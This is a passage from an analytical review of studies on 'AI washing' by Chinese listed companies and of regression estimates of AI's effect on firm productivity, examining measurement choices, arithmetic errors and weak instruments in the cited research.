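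Neither case concerned AI, but in June 2026 the CSRC pledged to crack down on companies and investors who use AI themes to inflate share prices (GMT Eight, *China Warns Against AI Stock Speculation*, 2026). In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied A-share disclosures from 2019 to mid-2025 and matched 1,247 of 88,412 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter), or 1.4%, to CSRC findings of AI-related disclosure violations. The true rate is presumably higher, because the CSRC doesn't catch every exaggeration.

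China's market regulator, which polices advertising by both listed and unlisted companies, published five model cases of unfair competition in AI on 6 February 2026. In one, it fined Hangzhou Boheng Culture Media 30,000 yuan for deceptive advertising, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 30’000 fine*.

Stock exchanges can also use a milder tool, the inquiry letter, to ask a company to explain its disclosures. 周 (2025), in *投资者互动与企业数字化转型言不由衷策略*, found that investors' questions on the exchanges' online platforms lead companies to disclose a lot about digital transformation while investing little in it, and that inquiry letters weaken this effect.

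### Comparing AI talk with investment

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, followed about 2,300 A-share companies from 2018 to mid-2025, leaving out financial and information technology companies. They scored each company's AI talk every quarter:

talk score = AI keyword density × (1 + exaggeration)

The vision-language model Qwen-VL rated exaggeration from 0 to 1 by comparing charts and other images in reports and investor slides with the text beside them. Ratings were near 0 for a chart of an AI model's measured accuracy and near 1 for a stock image beside grand claims. On 500 documents, the ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.81).

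Wen and Guo compared the talk score with an index of investment built from three things: the share of invention patents among a company's new patents, newly capitalised software and data assets relative to revenue, and the share of pay that goes to technical R&D staff. Companies that talked more tended to invest slightly more. A talk score one standard deviation higher predicted an investment index 0.052 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. When Wen and Guo compared each company with itself over time, the figure fell to 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.02, so they found no clear sign that a company invests more after it starts talking more. Among companies short of finance, more talk predicted slightly less investment.

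This doesn't show that plain word counts are worthless. A company with a keyword density of 10 and an exaggeration rating of 0 gets the same score, 10, as one with a density of 5 and a rating of 1, although a plain count would put the first well ahead. But a plain count might have failed too, because the rating can at most double a score and keyword density probably varies far more than that between companies. Wen and Guo did not run that test on the plain count. They tried it only on share returns, where it explained 19.5% of the variation, compared with 27.8% for the full score.

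The investment index is also a weak measure of AI activity. It counts invention patents of every kind and the pay of all technical R&D staff, so a drug company that patents molecules would score high. The casting factory rents its inspection model, which might not raise its score at all. Patents also take time, and the test covers only the next four quarters.

Li's American study avoids the first of these problems by measuring action as AI expertise in employees' résumés, and it found the same pattern. Companies that talked more about AI also had more AI staff, but an increase in talk did not predict an increase in staff. However, Li counted only talk about plans to develop AI in-house. The result therefore casts doubt on measures that include plans, but it provides little evidence about statements that a company already uses AI.

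Wen and Guo's best evidence of deliberate exaggeration is how companies behaved after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among companies that had previously talked a lot about AI but invested little in it, talk rose by 0.385 standard deviations relative to other companies, while the investment index fell by 0.215. Companies chosen for extreme values usually move back towards the average, so a move further away is hard to explain by chance. Companies that talked a lot and invested little had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

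### How common exaggeration is

Wen and Guo classed 12.4% of firm-quarters as AI washing. They counted a firm-quarter if the company's talk score was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% of firm-quarters would meet both conditions (30% × 50%). Companies with high talk scores were therefore a little less likely than others to invest little. The 12.4% depends mostly on the cutoffs Wen and Guo chose, so it can't be used to estimate how many companies exaggerate.

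Wen and Guo give a higher figure, which they attribute to a 2025 article by Wang and Qiu in *Management World*. They say the article found that about 30% of A-share companies showed some degree of catering (telling investors what they want to hear) in digital-transformation announcements. In their paper on detection, they cite the same article for a 12–15% rate of gaps between AI talk and AI action. The two figures might describe different things, since "some degree" of catering can include minor cases and digital transformation is broader than AI. But searches for the title they give do not turn up the article, so neither figure is a sound basis for correcting other estimates.

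### Comparing AI talk with patents

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, define AI washing as AI talk that a company's patents do not explain. Their sample has 34,924 company-year observations from 2015 to 2024. For each year up to 2020, they used a regression to predict the number of AI words in a company's annual report from its AI patents, size, finances and industry. Their measure of AI washing is the actual number of AI words minus the predicted number, both in logarithms. They label a company an AI washer if this difference was above zero on average.

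This method would label some companies AI washers even if every company told the truth, because some companies always fall above a regression line. The casting factory has no AI patents, so it could be labeled an AI washer for accurately describing the inspection model it rents. Xu and colleagues reply that trade secrets cannot explain a lot of talk with few patents, because companies relying on secrecy would keep quiet. But a company can advertise that it uses AI and still keep its methods secret.

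To show that the measure captures deception, the researchers tested whether it predicted other events. A company that used about 2.7 times as many AI words as predicted (an excess of one unit) was 1.9 percentage points more likely to receive an innovation subsidy the next year, after allowing for whether it already had one. It was also 0.7 points more likely to commit a regulatory violation. It was no more likely to receive a regulatory inquiry the next year, but was 0.6 points more likely to receive one the year after that.

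The subsidies could just as well have gone to companies that really were adopting AI. The violations are harder to explain innocently, though the difference is small and they may not have involved AI. Xu and colleagues also report that a larger excess predicts fewer AI patents the next year. That result may partly come from how the excess is measured, because a company with few patents this year gets a larger excess and will probably have few next year too.

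The same study suggests that AI talk once lowered companies' borrowing costs. In 2015, each unit of excess AI talk was associated with borrowing costs 0.154 percentage points lower, against an average cost of 1.69% of liabilities. In 2021 China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, and AI washers' borrowing costs then rose by 0.125 points relative to those of other companies. Xu and colleagues argue that the plan led lenders to check AI claims more carefully. They found no significant difference in the two groups' trends before the plan, but the discount per unit had already shrunk to 0.070 points by 2020, so lenders may have grown sceptical earlier.

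After 2021 the supposed AI washers also wrote relatively less about AI and patented more. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of market discipline, but the same change would appear if many of these firms were early adopters whose patents came later, and so had been wrongly labelled. Wen and Guo found that the firms they suspected of AI washing moved in the opposite direction after ChatGPT's release, so the two studies can hardly both describe the typical AI washer.

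Two further studies link AI washing to weaker innovation. In one, *How Does AI-Washing Inhibit Corporate Innovation?*, Huang and Wang (2026) also measure AI washing by comparing report text with AI patents. They find that firms that do more of it produce fewer and lower-quality innovations and show no improvement in operating efficiency, which they attribute to spending on marketing and investor relations. Because their measure of AI washing uses AI patents, it would be partly related by construction to any measure of innovation that also counts those patents.

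Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, studied 5,424 A-share companies from 2006 to 2024. They used Baidu's language model ERNIE to separate sentences about AI that contain checkable facts from vague ones about plans and visions. Their index works out to the logarithm of one plus the number of vague sentences, and a one-unit increase was associated with about 14% fewer green patent applications. The index doesn't measure whether companies do what they say. Factual sentences don't affect it either, so a company with ten vague sentences and a hundred factual ones scores worse than a company with five vague ones and nothing else.

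The tables in that study also contain odd values. The highest index value implies about 2,500 vague AI sentences in one company's management discussion. Several entries are runs of consecutive digits, such as a mean of 2.3456 and a standard deviation of 0.5678 for company age. The study reports one coefficient for the behaviour of other companies in the industry as significant, although it is only 1.3 times its standard error. The 14% figure deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

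### Whether text is still worth using

Researchers disagree about text measures of digital adoption. 钟 and 李 (2024), in *Enterprise Digital Transformation*, reviewed the available measures and judged the analysis of annual reports fairly reasonable. 冯, 吕 and 赵 (2024), in *Cool Reflections on Hot Topics*, concluded that most of the common measures do not capture digital transformation effectively.

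The best support for using company text to measure adoption comes from studies that classify sentences instead of counting words. In *Measurement Problem of Enterprise Digital Transformation*, researchers labelled sentences from listed companies' 2006–2020 reports by hand, trained several models on them and applied the most accurate, a version of ERNIE. The new measure did better than older ones when checked against other data. It also showed a link between better financial performance and AI, cloud computing and big data, but no such link for blockchain. If the measure were picking up only boasting, blockchain should have shown the same link.

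Passages about AI in company filings are fairly easy to find but harder to interpret. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that most AI-relevant paragraphs in large American companies' annual filings contain "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "AI" or "ML". *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) compared a language model with human readers on 474 AI passages from annual reports. The model found 97% of the passages that described adoption, but only 57% of the passages it labelled as adoption actually described it. A model that applies the label this loosely could count a good deal of exaggeration as real use.

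Word counts may also be becoming a less reliable measure of AI use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) finds that statements of actual AI use in American filings have increased, but more slowly than mentions of AI overall. A mention of AI is therefore less likely to refer to a working system in a recent filing than in an older one. Chinese reports may well have changed in the same way, since Wen and Guo report that the number of A-share companies mentioning AI in quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380% between late 2022 and mid-2025.

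### Which way exaggeration biases a productivity estimate

Suppose a company's AI score is the sum of its real use and its exaggeration, and that the two are unrelated. A regression of productivity on the score then gives a weighted average:

estimated effect = w × true effect of AI + (1 − w) × productivity gap that goes with exaggeration

Here w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real use. The productivity gap is how much more productive companies are, for reasons other than AI, for each additional unit of exaggeration. If w is two-thirds, the true effect is 4% and exaggeration is unrelated to productivity, the estimate is about 2.7%. Random error would shrink the estimate by the same amount.

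If weak companies exaggerate most, the estimate shrinks further, to about 1.7% with a gap of −3%. If companies exaggerate while they are growing or receiving subsidies, the gap is positive, and the estimate is too high whenever the gap exceeds the true effect. A gap of +7% gives an estimate of 5%. If AI had no effect, the same gap would still produce an estimate of 2.3%.

The evidence is mixed on which companies overstate their use of AI. Li found AI washing more common among smaller American companies with less capital, and Wen and Guo found the widest gap between AI talk and AI investment among companies short of finance. But *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025), which counts AI terms in company disclosures, finds more of them at financially healthy companies, though some of that difference may reflect real use. The subsidies and cheap credit in Xu and colleagues'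 data push up estimates of AI's effect on revenue per worker. A company that borrows cheaply because it talks about AI can buy ordinary machines, which raise revenue per worker even if it has no AI. Total factor productivity (TFP) is less exposed to this error because it accounts for capital.

Simple comparisons between companies therefore probably overstate the effect of AI. Fixed effects remove lasting differences in how healthy companies are and how much they exaggerate, so the remaining bias depends on whether a company exaggerates more in good years or bad ones. Talking up AI to win orders during an expansion biases the estimate upwards, while doing so to distract investors from falling sales biases it downwards.

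Either bias grows when talk about AI spreads faster than its use. If w, the share of companies talking about AI that actually use it, falls from two-thirds to one-third, a true effect of 4% appears as 6% when growing companies exaggerate most and as a loss of about 0.7% when weak companies do.

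## The size of the effect in regressions on listed firms

Almost all studies of AI in China's listed firms find that companies with more AI have higher TFP. The reported gains run from a fraction of 1% to more than 14%, but much of that range comes from differences in units, and some of it from mistakes in arithmetic. Most of the studies run a fixed-effects regression of log TFP on a measure of AI, usually with controls for company size, age, debt and profitability. A coefficient (b) of 0.05 means that a one-unit increase in the AI measure is associated with about 5% higher TFP (the exact figure is eᵇ − 1, or 5.1%).

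### The main estimates

Two studies measure AI by counting patents. He and Guo identified AI patents with their language-model classifier and used the logarithm of one plus each company's yearly count. Xu Ruifeng (2023), in *数字经济浪潮下的人工智能技术*, searched patent titles and abstracts for AI keywords and used the raw count.

Two more studies count words in annual reports. *Whether, How and When Do Artificial Intelligence Technologies Improve Enterprise Total Factor Productivity?* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) searches for 73 AI terms. *AI-Driven Productivity Gains* (Gao and Feng, 2023) divides the number of AI words in the management discussion by the length of that section. *The sustainability payoff of AI* (Jian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 1 that combines AI jobs, AI investment, AI patents and report text.

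| Study | Company-years and period | AI measure | Estimate (b) | Meaning in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Guo | 30,379, 2010–2022 | ln(AI patents + 1) | 0.0549 | 3.9% for a first AI patent |
| Xu Ruifeng | 24,741, 2012–2022 | AI patents | 0.0008 | 0.08% per patent |
| Cao and colleagues | 40,960, 2003–2022 | ln(AI words + 1) | 0.046 | 3.2% for a first AI word |
| Gao and Feng | 20,904, 2010–2021, manufacturers only | AI words ÷ length of section | 0.142 | Depends on the scale of the ratio |
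| Jian and colleagues | 68,903, 2011–2023 | AI score, 0 to 1 | 0.1036 | 10.9% for moving from 0 to 1 |

The last column differs from what three of the studies report. He and Guo's main result is that 10% more AI innovation raises TFP by about 8.2%. According to a footnote, they multiplied 0.0549 by 10 and divided by 6.72, the average of log TFP. But a 10% increase adds only about 0.095 to the logarithm of a count, and a difference in log TFP is already a proportion, so it should not be divided by the average. The correct figure is about 0.5%.

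Xu Ruifeng made the same division, and in that case it greatly understated the estimated effect. A hundred AI patents at 0.0008 each add up to 0.08, or 8.3% more TFP, but the working paper reports 1.12%. It then converts the coefficient correctly, multiplying 0.0008 by average revenue of 13.6 billion yuan to value each AI patent at 10.88 million yuan.

Gao and Feng report that "every 1% increase" in AI penetration raises TFP by 14.2%. This cannot mean 1% more AI words, as most people would assume, because 10% more would then more than triple a company's productivity. In the study's formula, 0.142 is the difference in log TFP associated with a one-unit difference in the ratio of AI words to all words in a company's report. If the ratio is a fraction, one unit is a report made up entirely of AI words, and an increase of one percentage point in AI words is associated with 0.14% higher TFP. If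 the ratio is a percentage, the same increase is associated with about 15% higher TFP.

Gao and Feng's other estimates suggest that AI penetration was linked more to firms' growth than to their efficiency. A one-unit increase in AI penetration was associated with increases of 0.199 in the logarithm of main business income and 0.227 in the logarithm of employment. Income per worker therefore did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

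Other studies also find a positive effect. Zhong and colleagues found that AI applications significantly increased listed companies' TFP, and He and Guo cite a 2024 article by Yao Jiaquan and colleagues as finding the same direction of effect. Du Chuanzhong, Cao Xiaoxi and Ren Junhui (*人工智能影响我国全要素生产率的机制与效应研究*, 2024) attribute AI's contribution to TFP to better allocation of inputs, lower costs and stronger R&D. He Gang and Tang Liyimo (*人工智能、劳动生产率与制造业转型升级*, 2024) report a gain in labour productivity among listed manufacturers from 2007 to 2022.

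### Why the estimates are not on one scale

He and Guo, and separately Xu Ruifeng, studied similar companies over nearly the same years, calculated TFP by the Olley-Pakes method and included firm and year effects. Yet a company's first AI patent is associated with 3.9% higher TFP in one study and 0.08% in the other, a nearly 50-fold difference. Most of the difference arises because the study with the larger estimate uses the logarithm of the patent count, which gives the first patent a lot of weight. The other uses the count itself, so the few companies with hundreds of patents largely determine the slope. For a company that goes from no AI patents to 100, the two estimates are much closer, at 29% and 8%.

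The patent counts also differ. Companies in He and Guo's sample average 2.4 AI patents a year, compared with 0.36 in Xu Ruifeng's, even though He and Guo left out software firms. Only 1,255 of the 24,741 company-years in Xu Ruifeng's data have any AI patents.

Researchers often compare such results by the difference in productivity associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in AI. This is 5.2% in Cao and colleagues' data, 5.1% in Jian and colleagues' and 0.4% in Xu Ruifeng's. These figures are easier to compare but still hard to interpret. One standard deviation is about five patents in Xu Ruifeng's sample, far more than a typical company files. In Cao and colleagues' sample, it is the difference between no AI words and two.

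The choice of TFP method matters almost as much. Cao and colleagues' estimate of 0.046 uses the Levinsohn-Petrin method. When they calculated TFP in three other ways, using the same companies and AI measure, they got 0.015, 0.017 and 0.065. Changing the TFP method alone can therefore change the estimate fourfold.

Cao and colleagues' regression also has industry and year effects but no firm effects. It compares different companies with each other, so if well-run companies write more about AI, their lasting advantage is counted as an effect of AI. The estimate fell from 0.099 with no controls or fixed effects to 0.046 with both. Company size is the most important control, since 10% more assets went with about 6% more TFP. A TFP measure that rises so steeply with size only partly measures efficiency, and the AI estimate depends on how well the controls account for size.

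Some controls instead make the estimated effect smaller. All five studies control for profitability, sales growth or both. If AI makes a company more productive, it should also raise profitability and sales growth, so holding these constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

### The 10% estimate

The AI variable in Jian and colleagues' article is meant to measure how intensively a company uses AI. A company counts as an adopter from the first year in which its score reaches 0.5. The variable is zero before that year and equals the company's score from that year on.

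The regression seems to have used a yes-or-no variable for adoption, so its result does not measure the effect of more or less intensive use. The reported variable has a mean of 0.3643 and a standard deviation of 0.4812. Because x² is no larger than x for any number x between 0 and 1, the variance of a variable in that range can be at most mean × (1 − mean). Here that is 0.3643 × 0.6357 = 0.2316, and its square root is 0.4812. The reported standard deviation is therefore the largest possible, which requires every value to be exactly 0 or 1. If adopters' scores had been spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, with the same overall mean, the standard deviation would have been about 0.39.

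A yes-or-no variable can still produce a valid estimate if adopters and other companies were on similar paths beforehand. Jian and colleagues tested this by estimating the TFP gap separately for each year around adoption:

| Year relative to adoption | TFP gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 0.162 | 0.239 |
| 3 years before | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| 2 years before | 0.111 | 0.169 |
| Adoption year | 0.130 | 0.103 |
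| 1 year after | 0.101 | 0.015 |
| 2 years after | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| 3 years after | 0.088 | 0.013 |

The productivity gaps before adoption, which the article describes as close to zero and insignificant, are insignificant but larger than the gaps after adoption. Taken at face value, adopters were already 12–18% more productive two to four years before they adopted AI, and adoption did not widen their lead. But the standard errors are so large that the test can't distinguish a big earlier lead from none. Four years before adoption, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% less productive to 88% more. (The standard errors here are the published coefficients divided by their t-statistics.)

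The standard errors are also odd. Each adopter has one adoption year and at most one year right after it, so the two estimates rest on about the same number of companies. Yet the standard error for the adoption year is seven times as large as the one for the year after. Sample size alone would produce that difference only if the adoption year had about one-fiftieth as many observations.

The total number of observations is also too high. Over 13 years, 68,903 company-years average 5,300 companies a year, close to the 5,583 listed in October 2026 after years of new listings. Zhu and colleagues collected 45,100 annual reports from Shanghai and Shenzhen companies for 2008 to 2022. Adding all 5,583 of today's companies for 2023 gives only about 50,700, even though that count starts three years before Jian and colleagues' sample. The Beijing exchange, which opened only in 2021, could add several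 hundred more. That leaves at least 17,000 observations unexplained. Some may be duplicates, which can arise when researchers merge company data with regional data, but the article doesn't include enough detail to check.

Two further results suggest that the AI variable picks up trends unrelated to a company's own AI. The article reports that a company's adoption is associated with 6% higher TFP across its region and industry. One company could hardly cause that, but the correlation would appear if companies tended to adopt AI in regions and industries where productivity was already rising. The article also presents green innovation as a channel through which AI raises productivity. Multiplying its two estimates for that channel (0.0017 × 0.0205) gives 0.000035, or about one three-thousandth of the total effect.

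The 10.9% is therefore not usable as a measure of what AI does for a listed company. AI may still have had a large effect on these companies, or none, since a faulty estimate is compatible with either. The faults don't carry over to other studies. He and Guo's sample works out at about 2,300 companies a year, which is plausible given that they excluded finance, software and troubled companies. Their arithmetic slip affects the headline figure but not the regression behind it.

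### Productive companies adopting AI

Zhong and colleagues found that large, profitable companies are more likely to use AI. This is the main reason to doubt that any of these estimates are causal, because the same pattern would appear if more productive firms adopted AI and it did nothing for their productivity. Firm effects don't remove this problem when a company has two good years and spends some of the profit on AI.

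Researchers often check for reverse causation by replacing this year's AI score with last year's, which this year's productivity cannot have caused. He and Guo's result stays positive and significant, and Cao and colleagues' estimate rises slightly, from 0.046 to 0.050. But a company that writes about AI one year usually does so the next, so the two scores are nearly the same. A company's good years also tend to follow one another. The check would be more convincing if it used changes in AI, or if researchers showed that productivity didn't rise before AI did.

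Sample selection may add to the problem. Stock exchanges put an "ST" ("special treatment") label on companies in financial trouble, and most of these studies drop those companies because their accounts are erratic. But a company whose expensive AI project pushed it into losses would then leave the sample just as the project's failure became visible. Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Digital Transformation on Productivity*, went further and kept only companies with unbroken records. Among the 986 companies left for 2007 to 2020, digital transformation was associated with higher TFP, mainly through AI technology.

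The timing of adoption can bias an estimate downwards. Suppose company A adopts AI in 2015 and company B in 2019, and AI raises each company's productivity by 2% a year from then on. Between 2018 and 2020, both gain 4% from AI, so a regression that uses A as a comparison for B finds no effect. Jian and colleagues' regression could have this error. Newer methods avoid it by comparing adopters only with companies that have not adopted yet.

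### Instruments that do not settle the matter

Most of the studies also use an instrumental variable and report that it confirms their result. The estimates with and without the instrument are often far apart:

| Study | Instrument | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Guo | Company's own AI patents a year earlier, scaled up by overall growth in AI patenting | 0.0549 | 0.0456 |
| Jian and colleagues | "Degree of AI development" | 0.1036 | 0.1560 |
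| Cao and colleagues | Average AI score in the same industry and year | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Xu Ruifeng | Post offices in the company's city in 1984 × national internet users a year earlier | 0.0008 | 0.7608 |

Xu Ruifeng's second figure is about 950 times the first and implies, implausibly, that a single AI patent more than doubles a company's productivity. This suggests that the instrument affects productivity in other ways, and that dividing by its very small effect on AI patents has magnified the error. The instrument is also weaker than the working paper reports. Its strength statistic of 56.6, against a threshold of 16.4, assumes that a company's errors are unrelated from year to year. The t-statistic of 3.71, which allows for such links, implies a strength statistic of about 14.

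Earlier studies used the post-office instrument for other variables. Xu Ruifeng explains that Huang Qunhui and colleagues used historical post and telephone figures in 2019 as an instrument for regional internet development, and that Yuan Chun and colleagues adapted the idea in 2021 for companies' digital transformation. Each use assumes that old post offices affect the outcome only through the variable being studied, which cannot be true of the internet, digital transformation and AI patents all at once. Each successful reuse of an instrument therefore makes it less credible in later studies.

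The other instruments also have weaknesses. An industry average moves with everything else that happens to the industry, so a boom that lifts both sales and AI spending would look like an effect of AI. (Cao and colleagues estimate an effect on TFP of 0.092. The 0.878 that their text gives as the effect is how strongly the instrument predicts AI.) He and Guo's instrument consists mostly of the company's own past patents, which reflect the same good management and spare cash that the instrument is meant to rule out. Gao and Feng used software revenue in a company's region, but regions with large software industries also have more engineers and richer customers.

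Jian and colleagues don't explain what their "degree of AI development" measures. It predicts a company's AI variable with a t-statistic of 215, so it may well be another measure of the same thing. Their instrumented regression also seems to omit the firm effects listed in its table. The estimate for company size rises from 0.26 to 0.59, which is almost exactly what Cao and colleagues found without firm effects.

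### Missing results

Journals may be more willing to publish positive results, and researchers may not write up the others. Suppose the true gain is 1%, and 100 teams each estimate it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. About ten would find a significantly positive effect. If only those were published, the average published estimate would be about 3.6%.

Luck of this kind cannot explain Cao and colleagues' estimate, which is 15 times its standard error. In samples this large, selection is more likely to come from the researchers' choices. A researcher who can choose among several dictionaries, TFP methods and sets of controls can pick from dozens of defensible estimates, and Cao and colleagues' own alternatives show how widely these can vary.

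Xu Ruifeng's results are closer to the significance threshold. Excluding the instrumental-variable estimate and one dynamic model, the working paper reports 12 versions of the main test, with t-statistics between 1.68 and 2.70, all above the 10% threshold of 1.65. The 12 versions use much the same data, so their results should be similar, and the pattern doesn't prove selective reporting. But because the data overlap so much, the later tests add little evidence to the first.

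Some studies report null results, mostly alongside a positive main finding. Gao and Feng found no significant gain at state-owned manufacturers, and Xu Ruifeng found none from AI patents for business and financial data processing. He and Guo's estimate for AI design patents, which protect a product's appearance, is 0.044, slightly above their 0.043 for invention patents. They conclude that design patents do little for productivity, but the estimate is insignificant only because it is less precise. If patents on appearance really are associated with as much extra TFP as patents on technology, general growth is a likelier explanation than AI.

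Some researchers expect the effect to change over time. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work in which AI has no significant effect at first, a positive effect as it spreads and a negative one at the extreme. Qu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues that found a curved relationship between digital transformation and TFP, but Qu's paper describes the curve as an inverted U in a table and a U in the text. Only the U fits a J-curve, in which losses come first.

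A meta-analysis, which combines many estimates statistically, could test whether imprecise studies report suspiciously large effects. A search found none on AI and TFP in listed Chinese firms, and conducting one would first require putting the estimates on a common scale. Some studies are easier to replicate than others. Xu and Song (2025) have released the data and code for *Is AI a Key Driving Force for Chinese Total Factor Productivity Growth?*, an article that seems to have grown out of Xu Ruifeng's working paper. Jian and colleagues state that they do not have permission to share their data. He and Guo left their robustness tables out of the article but offer them on request.

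### Firms in richer countries

Castellacci describes the productivity effects in recent firm-level research, mostly on richer countries, as positive on average but limited in size. In a sample of EU and US firms, AI adopters had about 4% higher labour productivity. Several of the Chinese figures are in the same range, but they are for TFP, while some of the 4% difference in labour productivity may reflect extra equipment.

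The clearest warning about selection comes from France, where only firms that develop their own AI are still more productive after correcting for which firms adopt it. If the same holds in China, the patent studies are more likely to have found a real effect than the word-count studies, because patents identify developers and word counts mix developers with buyers.

American results also depend on how AI is measured. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) reports that studies using AI patents find higher productivity, while those using AI skills in job advertisements find no robust link to labour productivity. The paper itself counts AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025, which is a measure closer to real products. Companies that brought these devices to market had higher labour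 productivity, but the evidence for higher profit margins was weaker. These companies sell AI, so the result is weak evidence about companies that only use it.

The 2% productivity loss in US census data fits the early part of a J-curve, but it is harder to reconcile with the Chinese estimates, in which productivity tends to rise at once. He and Guo find higher TFP in the same year as the patent, before most companies could have put an invention to use, and Jian and colleagues' estimates are larger one year after adoption than two or three years after. Chinese companies may have avoided the costs of reorganising, or adopted AI before the data show it. But an immediate gain would also appear if companies took up AI, or began to write about it, when business was already good.

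## Why results differ between industries and firms

An average across all listed companies can hide gains from AI at some and losses at others. Zeng and colleagues argue that much of the difference depends on whether inventors outside the firm have already worked out how to combine AI with its technology. In drug discovery, one of their examples, early AI projects often fell short because biological data were fragmented or inaccessible and simulation models were crude, problems that no single company could fix. Results improved once large biological databases and better computational chemistry became available.

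### How a technical field gets its score

Patent offices assign each invention to one or more technical classes, such as B23Q for machine-tool parts. Zeng and colleagues took a list of AI-related classes from official Chinese documents. For each year, they counted how often every other class appeared on the same patent as an AI class, ranked the classes by this count and divided the ranking into ten equal groups. Classes in the top group score 1, those in the next group 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. A class that never appears with an AI class scores 0.

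A firm's domain AI readiness is the average score of its classes, weighted by its patents in each. A company with six patents in a class scored 0.9 and four in a class scored 0.2 gets:

(6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.62

The average in the sample was 0.48. Counting how often each patent class appears alongside AI favours large classes, simply because they contain more patents. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise using the share of each class's patents that involve AI, and got a similar result.

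Ranking prevents one prolific company from raising its field's score much, but it also makes each field's readiness depend on how it compares with other fields. Between 2016 and 2022, AI patents involving "human necessities" (a patent section that includes food and medicine) grew more than tenfold, while those involving electricity only doubled. An electrical class could therefore fall in the ranking even as AI became more common in it. The score also means little for hotel chains or retailers that seldom file patents.

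### AI's payoff at different levels of readiness

Zeng and colleagues used readiness to predict the next year's productivity at over 3,000 listed firms from 2016 to 2022. Their AI capability index combines AI words in annual reports, AI-related job advertisements and AI assets. The regression has firm and year effects and controls for size, debt and market valuation. For revenue per worker, the main terms are:

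next year's ln(revenue per worker) = −0.0297 × AI + 0.0028 × readiness + 0.0272 × (AI × readiness) + other factors

For TFP, the coefficient on AI is −0.0299 and the coefficient on the product of AI and readiness is 0.0157. More AI is therefore associated with lower productivity in a firm with zero readiness, and the loss shrinks as readiness rises.

Zeng and colleagues express the size of this interaction by comparing firms with equal AI capability. For each unit of AI capability, firms with a readiness of 1 have labour productivity about 3% of a standard deviation higher than those with a readiness of 0, and TFP about 2% of a standard deviation higher. For the hypothetical casting factory, which earns 500,000 yuan per worker, the labour productivity difference is about 14,000 yuan per worker a year.

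This difference is small for a comparison between the two ends of the scale. When readiness is one standard deviation higher, the return to one standard deviation more AI capability rises by only about 0.5% of revenue per worker. Productivity varies far more for other reasons. A company one standard deviation above average has about 2.3 times the average revenue per worker. The TFP result is also statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level.

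The table below applies the coefficients to three levels of readiness. Each figure is the difference in next year's productivity associated with one more unit of AI capability (about 1.6 standard deviations). The last two rows use a version of readiness that holds each firm's mix of patents constant.

| Outcome | Readiness 0 | Average readiness | Readiness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per worker | −2.9% | −1.7% | −0.2% |
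| TFP | −2.9% | −2.2% | −1.4% |
| Revenue per worker, patent mix held constant | −7.4% | −3.7% | +0.5% |
| TFP, patent mix held constant | −5.6% | −3.4% | −0.9% |

The regression by Zeng and colleagues mainly shows that productivity losses from AI are smaller in fields of high readiness. They write that the overall effect in these fields is positive, but their coefficients hardly support this. Even at the highest possible readiness score, the effect is close to zero for revenue per worker and negative for TFP. They don't report margins of error for these combined estimates, so a small gain remains possible.

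The loss at the average firm differs from the gains found in most other studies of listed firms. Part of the difference may come from the index, which counts hiring and equipment. Firms pay for both before they benefit, which would fit the early part of a J-curve.

The index also covers much more than AI. Its keywords for assets include "computer", "server", "software" and "website", and the average of the logged values corresponds to roughly 200 million yuan of "AI assets" per company. Much of that must be ordinary information technology. The positive interaction might therefore mean only that information technology of any kind raises productivity more in fields close to computing. The interaction doesn't seem to come from companies that develop AI, since it grew to 0.091 for revenue per worker when Zeng and colleagues removed every company that had filed AI patents.

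### Changes in the field and changes in the firm

A firm's readiness can rise because other inventors start using AI in its fields, or because the firm shifts its patenting towards fields with higher scores. Suppose the company with a readiness of 0.62 keeps filing the same patents, while other inventors' use of AI raises the score of its weaker field from 0.2 to 0.6. Its readiness rises to 0.78. If the scores stay the same but the company now files eight patents in its stronger field and two in the weaker one, its readiness rises to 0.76.

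To separate progress in the field from firms' moves into AI-friendly fields, Zeng and colleagues built two measures. The first pools all of a firm's patents from 2016 to 2022, so only the class scores change from year to year. The second fixes the class scores by pooling the AI patents of all seven years, so only the firm's patents change. With the firm's patents fixed, the interaction was 0.082 for revenue per worker and 0.048 for TFP, about three times the main estimates. With the class scores fixed, it was 0.020 and −0.003, and neither was significant. They conclude that firms benefit from AI because of progress in the field, and that moving into AI-friendly fields brings no extra gain.

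The evidence that a firm's own move doesn't help is weaker than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.020 runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, which easily includes the main estimate of 0.027. The standard error on readiness itself is also oddly small in the regression for that measure. It is 0.0001, compared with 0.0077 in the main regression, although both measures are supposed to run from 0 to 1 and have nearly the same spread. The regression may have used a different scale from the one described.

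The 0.082 is also hard to interpret as the effect of progress over time because, as Zeng and colleagues note, readiness varies little within firms. AI capability does change, so the interaction largely compares companies that expanded AI in ready fields with companies that expanded it in unready ones. These companies might differ in many other ways, such as their engineers or customers. A more direct test would follow companies whose AI capability stayed the same while their field's readiness score rose sharply.

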